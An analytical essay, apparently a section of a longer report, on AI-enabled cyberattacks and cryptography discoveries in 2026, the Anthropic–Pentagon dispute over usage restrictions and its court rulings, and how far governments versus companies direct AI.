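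Japan has better data because companies must report a breach of personal data within three to five days of discovering it. The privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month from April to June. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article on the Japanese site Nippon.com, puts the number of records exposed since April at 260 million, more than twice Japan's population, so the total must count many people more than once. The article also notes that one attack on a cloud provider can affect many customers, so the 830 reports may represent considerably fewer attacks.

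A separate count by the MM Research Institute, a Tokyo firm, shows a smaller rise. It found 454 leaks from cyberattacks between January and September, 49% more than a year earlier, according to *Surging Cyberattacks Target Data of Smaller Japanese Companies* (2026). For October alone it found 193 incidents, 138% more than in September, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, summarising the Financial Times. The two counts used different methods, and both found a jump in October. Neither records which attackers used AI. Experts infer its role from the timing and speed of the attacks.

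On 5 December the FBI warned, without giving a count, that hackers had been using AI tools since at least October against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement. Its notice named no victims and said that people still direct the tools, according to Mynet's *FBI'dan yapay zeka uyarısı geldi*. The last point fits the NCSC's 2025 forecast that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* cites a New York Times report that American officials increasingly suspect hackers linked to China of using one of the free tools to break into an unclassified CIA system and an FBI database. The United States has not publicly confirmed this, and China denies it.

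### The cryptography affair

AI was also finding flaws in the mathematics of cryptography. In July, researchers using Mythos significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, though this affected no working system (Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026)). HAWK was a candidate for "post-quantum" cryptography, which relies on mathematical problems that should be hard to solve even with a future quantum computer. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought the timing was ideal because the world was still choosing its new systems and could drop the weak ones.

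On 30 November Anthropic published four more papers, on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. Rumours had spread for days that AI had broken the internet's encryption. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) describes how a group of cryptographers reviewed the results and found no practical break. The new attack would need more computation than known attacks.

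A second set of discoveries remains secret. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect some cryptography now in use. They did not say which cryptography was affected, and they saw no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. The NCSC's technical director told the Financial Times that the discovery was new and valid. The next day Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a common standard of the older kind, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*.

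The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, the NSA wanted any further work confined to small teams that coordinate closely with it. The NSA did not immediately answer questions from the news agency AFP (Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026)).

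In a joint statement on 5 December, which OpenAI published on its website, the two companies said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government. They did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings, were withholding their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

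The statement cites Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on cryptography. Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) supports careful disclosure but objects to slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The companies' experience supports this, because if two of them found weaknesses separately within months, a third could too.

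The strongest argument for the NSA's request is that repairs are slow. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to replace their own encryption in the first half of 2027, but the American government's deadline for its critical systems is the end of 2030, according to AFCEA, an association for defence communications. If research finds weaknesses faster than organisations can replace their systems, knowledge of those weaknesses becomes worth stealing. A pause at two American companies would prevent some of these discoveries, but a laboratory in another country could still make them. A pause would also leave defenders less sure which systems to replace first.

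### Who gained

The American government gained knowledge that most other states lack. The NSA both protects American systems and intercepts foreign communications, and knowing about a weakness in shared encryption mathematics helps it do both. There is no public evidence that it has used these discoveries to spy, and it has made them less useful for spying by urging everyone to change their encryption. But many foreign ministries will be slow to change. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, according to Scripps News' *AI advances could threaten the encryption protecting your data*, and the United States could do the same.

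States without early access also gained. Russian hackers adapt open models instead of building their own, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. Criminals probably gained more relative to what they could do before, since they started with less expertise. State and criminal hackers use the same tools and are often hard to tell apart.

Larger organisations defended themselves better than smaller ones. A software company with its own security staff can use AI to search its code and repair it, and some of these companies had Mythos for months before anyone else had anything like it. A small manufacturer with one overworked technician did not benefit directly. According to the MM Research Institute, leaks at Japanese firms with up to 300 employees nearly doubled, while those at firms with more than 1,000 rose by a third. Britain is spending £60 million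 on the first phase of a national "Cyber Shield" and £70 million on a centre to find weaknesses across the economy, which could help organisations that can't find their own.

### What the delay was worth

From early April to October, no open-weight model seems to have matched Mythos, which gave vetted defenders time to fix flaws. That time is useful where a single supplier can repair a flaw and send out an update, provided users receive it soon enough. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks on Firefox flaws, for about $1,000 each, before the repairs reached users.

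But most of the attacks the NCSC saw in the autumn relied on passwords and settings that thousands of separate organisations had neglected, rather than on hidden flaws in major products. Early access for Apple or Google could not have fixed those passwords and settings. Attackers may have used easy routes because Mythos had helped to close the harder ones. Counting the serious flaws that the partners repaired before October, and the customers who had installed the repairs, would help to show whether that happened. Six months is far too short for the encryption migration, which will take years.

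Mann left open whether modern states can keep techniques of power out of private hands, as ancient states failed to do with writing. AI hacking skill began in private hands, and the American government showed in June that it could cut off access to a hosted model almost overnight. It could not do the same with Chinese developers who publish their models' weights. It could therefore delay the spread of the technique by only months, while somewhat weakening its allies' defences.

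Mathematics may be easier to keep secret, because a government needs to watch only a few people, but secrecy doesn't prevent rediscovery. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised essentially the system now called RSA. GCHQ kept his work secret until 1997, but three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published the same idea in 1977, so Britain had the technique to itself for four years.

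## Whether governments or companies direct AI, 2025 to 2026

The American government buys from the companies that build the most capable AI models, so it lacks the control GCHQ had as Cocks's employer, which let it keep his discovery secret. In early 2026 one of those companies, Anthropic, refused the Pentagon's terms. The dispute is unusually well documented because emails between the two became evidence in court.

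### Two restrictions on a military model

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms of use for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers. They permitted offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

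These limits existed only in the contract. Once Anthropic had supplied the model to the Pentagon or one of its contractors, the company could not read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Unlike customers with hosted access, the military had something close to its own copy.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous killing. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers never anticipated. For instance, an agency may lawfully buy commercial data about people's movements, and AI could turn it into a record of where each of millions of people goes.

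The Pentagon answered that the military decides, within the law, how to use what it buys. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts permit any lawful use. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had suggested in December that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. A commander would understandably dislike that arrangement. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a pro-Trump policy institute, that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

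### The designation and the courts

On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic as a danger to national security while also treating it as essential.

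Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for agencies that depended on them. Hegseth also barred every military contractor from any commercial dealings with the company. The war with Iran began on 28 February, while Claude was still part of the Pentagon's Maven system.

Negotiations continued, and on 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". The two sides reached no agreement, and Anthropic sued on 9 March. It had to file in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it under two laws.

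In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused a law that Congress wrote to prevent sabotage by adversaries. She rejected a separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

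The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation, citing the war (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority said the case depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a future version would refuse authorised military tasks.

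The government had by then abandoned its claim that Anthropic could tamper with a model already in military use. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Taken literally, this reasoning would apply to almost every AI supplier, because they all train their models and nearly all build them to refuse some requests. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, 2026).

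Anthropic filed that request on 13 October. On 18 November the government asked the full court to reject it (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. For now the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its systems and its contractors' defence work, but the designation does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

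### What each side could withhold

The Pentagon kept using Claude past its own phase-out deadline. It announced on 5 October that it had stopped, 220 days after Trump's order and more than five weeks after the deadline. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* cites people who said the department had used Claude against Iran as recently as the previous week. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, said the delay showed that such models are "not just plug and play".

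The Pentagon replaced Claude within eight months, in the middle of a war. Belfiore (2026), in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, reports that Maven now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as well as open-weight ones. Palantir's Shyam Sankar said the change had not disrupted operations, but he sells the platform and has an interest in making a change of model sound easy.

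Anthropic could refuse to sign, but it couldn't stop the Pentagon from using the copies of Claude it already had, or check whether the Pentagon was observing the two restrictions. Anthropic had leverage because replacing Claude would take work and because it had models it had yet to sell. In April, weeks after the blacklisting, it announced Mythos. White House officials met Amodei on 17 April to discuss working together, and Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos.

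The government's leverage came mainly from Anthropic's competitors. Google, xAI and OpenAI signed contracts with the Pentagon while the case went through the courts. Losing the original agreement would have cost Anthropic at most $100 million a year, a tiny part of its revenue. Hegseth's order to contractors was a much greater threat to the company, because much of American industry does some business with the military. Anthropic told the court that the government's measures, taken in full, could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026, and more than 100 business customers contacted it in alarm. Lin's injunction stopped most of that damage.

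The Pentagon got the clause it wanted from other companies, while Anthropic kept its restrictions and lost the Pentagon as a customer. The result might have been different if no rival had a comparable model, because the Pentagon would then have had to accept the restrictions or try to compel the company, and nobody knows how well engineers work under compulsion.

### Voluntary rules and a task force

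Four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic, Amodei signed an agreement at the White House, as did the heads of Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and make a board committee responsible for fixing problems. They also promised to prevent their models from unintentionally hacking into other systems.

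Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The accord creates no government auditor and no common testing method, so each company can choose who examines it and how (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The text does allow for its measures to become law later.

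On 4 October Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office, and Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator in the Anthropic dispute. It reports to the president and the White House chief of staff (Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI*). It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do.

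Clayton is a lawyer and former financial regulator. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* quotes him as saying that "the risk of not being first is high". The task force will not do its own AI research. Its most important effect so far may be to put an intelligence chief in charge of coordinating policy while the intelligence agencies want a larger role in evaluating advanced models.

### The four tests

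The table applies the four tests of state mediation, drawn from the history of industrialisation, to the two leading AI powers and to Britain, a middle power.

| Test | United States | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state builds or runs the networks | Not met | Partly met | Not met |
| It turns the technology to national ends | Met | Met | Not met |
| It learns the technique itself | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
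| Its institutions settle the conflicts | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |

#### Building and running the networks

For AI, the equivalents of track and wire are data centres, chips and electricity supply. In the United States, private companies own nearly all the data centres and are paying for the current expansion. The Stargate project, which OpenAI and its partners announced at the White House in January 2025, was to cost $500 billion of private money. The government has offered federal land for data centres, and in August 2025 it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. It can also refuse permits and export licences, but it doesn't decide how many data centres are built or whose work they run, so the test is not met.

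China's government plays a larger part in directing AI. State companies run the electricity grid and the telephone networks, and since 2022 a national plan has steered new data centres towards eight regional hubs, several of them in the west, where electricity is cheap. In January 2025 state investors set up a 60 billion yuan fund for AI, but a month later Alibaba alone promised to spend 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud computing over three years. The state chooses many of the sites and supplies the electricity, while private companies own much of the computing capacity, so the government partly directs AI.

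The British government paid for the Isambard-AI supercomputer, but in September 2025 Microsoft announced one in Britain with more than four times as many Nvidia processors. Microsoft's machine was part of £31 billion of investment promised by American technology companies. Isambard-AI is valuable to researchers, but most British users and ministries depend on foreign companies' networks.

#### National ends

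Washington has used chip controls, export promotion and the June 2026 cut-off for national ends. Its reversals on chips for China came partly under pressure from Nvidia, so companies arguably help define the national interest that the controls serve. But companies still gave up sales they wanted because officials told them to, so the test is met.

In China too, the government has overridden companies, keeping out Nvidia chips that they wanted. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published an "AI Plus" plan that called for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Such targets are hard to verify, but officials and state companies know that their superiors will ask about them. China has no single AI law and regulates AI through narrower measures, such as its rules on chatbots.

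Britain also has a plan, and promised up to £500 million in 2025 for a unit to support British AI companies. But a state fails this test when foreign suppliers set the terms, and in June British users lost access to a model because of an American decision that the British government had no say in. Even DeepMind, the best-known British AI company, has belonged to Google since 2014. The Netherlands or South Korea would do better on this test because they have leverage in the chip supply chain.

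#### Learning the technique

No government is known to have trained a model as good as the best commercial ones. The Pentagon tests models before using them and can now run several side by side. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports early deployments of frontier models adapted for the military. But the Pentagon replaced one supplier with others, and Palantir still provides the platform. The Soviet state went further by running its own systems of accounting and surveillance.

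The Chinese state has moved further into making models. China Telecom, a state company, said in 2024 that it had trained a trillion-parameter model on Chinese chips. But the country's strongest models come from private companies such as Moonshot, which officials can influence in other ways. In 2021, for example, a state-backed investor took 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary and a seat on its board. A board seat lets the investor's director object to company decisions, but it doesn't give officials the expertise to train models themselves.

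Britain is strong at testing frontier models. Its AI Security Institute measures what they can do, and its results are among the best public evidence on AI hacking. However, the institute relies on companies for early access to their models, which no law obliges them to give. In other areas, the government mostly buys technology from companies. For example, the NHS in England runs a data platform on Palantir's software under a 2023 contract worth £330 million.

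#### Settling the conflicts

The Anthropic case is good evidence that American institutions can contain a conflict over AI. The company sued, and the government obeyed an injunction for five months while arguing against it. But the test is only partly met, because the president and the defence secretary announced their penalties on social media before completing the procedure the law required, and the rules on dangerous models are still promises that no court can enforce.

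Chinese tribunals settle some disputes between workers and employers. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities published in December 2025, arbitrators ruled that a company could not lawfully dismiss a man just because AI had taken over his job collecting map data. People who object to police cameras or political censorship have no comparable forum. Regulators can end a dispute with a company by order, as they did over Meta's takeover of Manus.

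In Britain the longest dispute has been over whether AI developers may train models on copyrighted work without permission. The House of Lords delayed a data bill over this several times in 2025, but the bill passed in June without the protection musicians and writers wanted. In November the High Court decided Getty Images' case against Stability AI, a London company. Getty had dropped its main claim about training during the trial because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. Neither Parliament nor the courts settled the dispute, and British copyright law may do little to restrain companies that train their models abroad.

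### Railways and telegraphs

Most industrial states also began with private railway and telegraph networks, or a mixture of private and public ones, so private ownership in 2026 doesn't prove that AI will stay outside state control. Britain's first commercial telegraph line opened in 1839, and the Post Office took over the inland companies in 1870. Prussia's first railway opened in 1838, four decades before the state began buying up most of its lines. Judging by these precedents, it is too early to expect nationalisation or a settled system of regulation, because ChatGPT is only four years old.

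AI can spread faster than railways did, which gives governments less time to respond. A railway took years to build, and Parliament had to approve each line before the company could force landowners to sell, so officials could learn about the technology while it spread. A company can release a new AI model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, and a rule that takes two years to write will apply to models several generations later. Data centres take longer to build than a model takes to release, so governments may find it easier to regulate AI through buildings and electricity than through the models.

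Private ownership can give a company little protection in wartime. The American government took over the privately owned railways in December 1917 and ran them until 1920. The trains, timetables and most of the staff stayed the same. A government that seized an AI company would get working models and many chips, but the researchers could leave, and without them the models would be out of date within a year. Anthropic did not accept the Pentagon's terms, and the Pentagon went on using Claude anyway, but it still needed some company to supply its next model.

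Nineteenth-century states could also acquire expertise more easily than governments can now. France trained railway engineers at its own state schools. When Britain's Post Office bought the telegraph companies, it kept most of their clerks, whose knowledge stayed useful because the equipment changed slowly. An AI researcher's knowledge becomes outdated much faster, and companies can pay salaries that no civil service would approve.

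Railways crossed borders only where two governments agreed on a junction, and trains from Prussia could not run directly onto Russia's broader-gauge track. Telegraph messages crossed more easily, but governments could tap or cut the cables that carried them. On 5 August 1914, the day after it declared war, Britain cut Germany's cables in the English Channel. Hosted AI models are vulnerable in the same way, as Anthropic's foreign customers learned in June, but no one can cut off access to an open-weight model that a user has already downloaded.

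### Who is in charge

In *The Technopolar Moment* (2021), the political scientist Ian Bremmer argued that the largest technology companies exercise a kind of sovereignty over digital space, where they write and enforce the rules. AI has since provided better examples of this. When Anthropic decided in April 2026 which organisations could use Mythos, no law specified which ones it should choose. Previously, it was mainly governments that decided who may hold a dangerous capability and who gets protection first.

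The best case that governments direct AI starts with what companies can't provide for themselves. Stephen Walt, another political scientist, replied to Bremmer the same year, arguing that technology companies still operate in a physical world that states control. A data centre stands on a government's territory and uses a grid that the government regulates. Companies also need courts to enforce their contracts, and when Anthropic wanted protection from one part of the American state, it turned to another. This dependence fits Mann's argument that groups outside the state need territorial regulation but cannot supply it. In June the White House overruled Anthropic's choice of Mythos users almost at once.

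A company can depend on a government, however, without the government directing its work. Most of the state's clear victories over AI companies have come from blocking something, such as a shipment of chips, access to a model or Meta's purchase of Manus. Governments have had much less success in telling companies what to build. Even their power to block has limits. In December, the National Security Agency reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, but neither company announced a pause.

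A third group of scholars thinks that asking whether governments or companies are in charge wrongly separates them, because they have come to depend on each other. In *The US–China rivalry and the emergence of state platform capitalism* (2023), Steve Rolf and Seth Schindler argue that the US and Chinese governments use their domestic technology companies to extend their power abroad, and that the companies gain markets and support in return. Stokols and Kollar also study states that act through domestic firms. Chinese police contracts, which helped the winning firms to export, fit this description well, as does the exemption for American companies in the November 2026 rule on foreign data centres. Mann, too, described infrastructural power as allowing the state and groups in society to influence each other.

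This view explains why American power and American companies' sales so often expand together. It explains the events of February 2026 badly, since a company that was an extension of the state would not have had to sue it. Its defenders can reply that the Pentagon moved to three other American companies, so the partnership survived even though one partner left. That reply is fair, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because both a quarrel and a reconciliation would confirm it.

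The three accounts also apply to different countries. In the United States and China, the third account is the most convincing on exports and warfare, where governments and companies mostly want the same things. Bremmer's account better describes the release of new models, at least in the United States, where companies still decide what to build and usually when to sell it. In Britain, Walt's argument holds for planning permission and electricity, but the government has to deal with a foreign company and, indirectly, a foreign government to get access to the best models.
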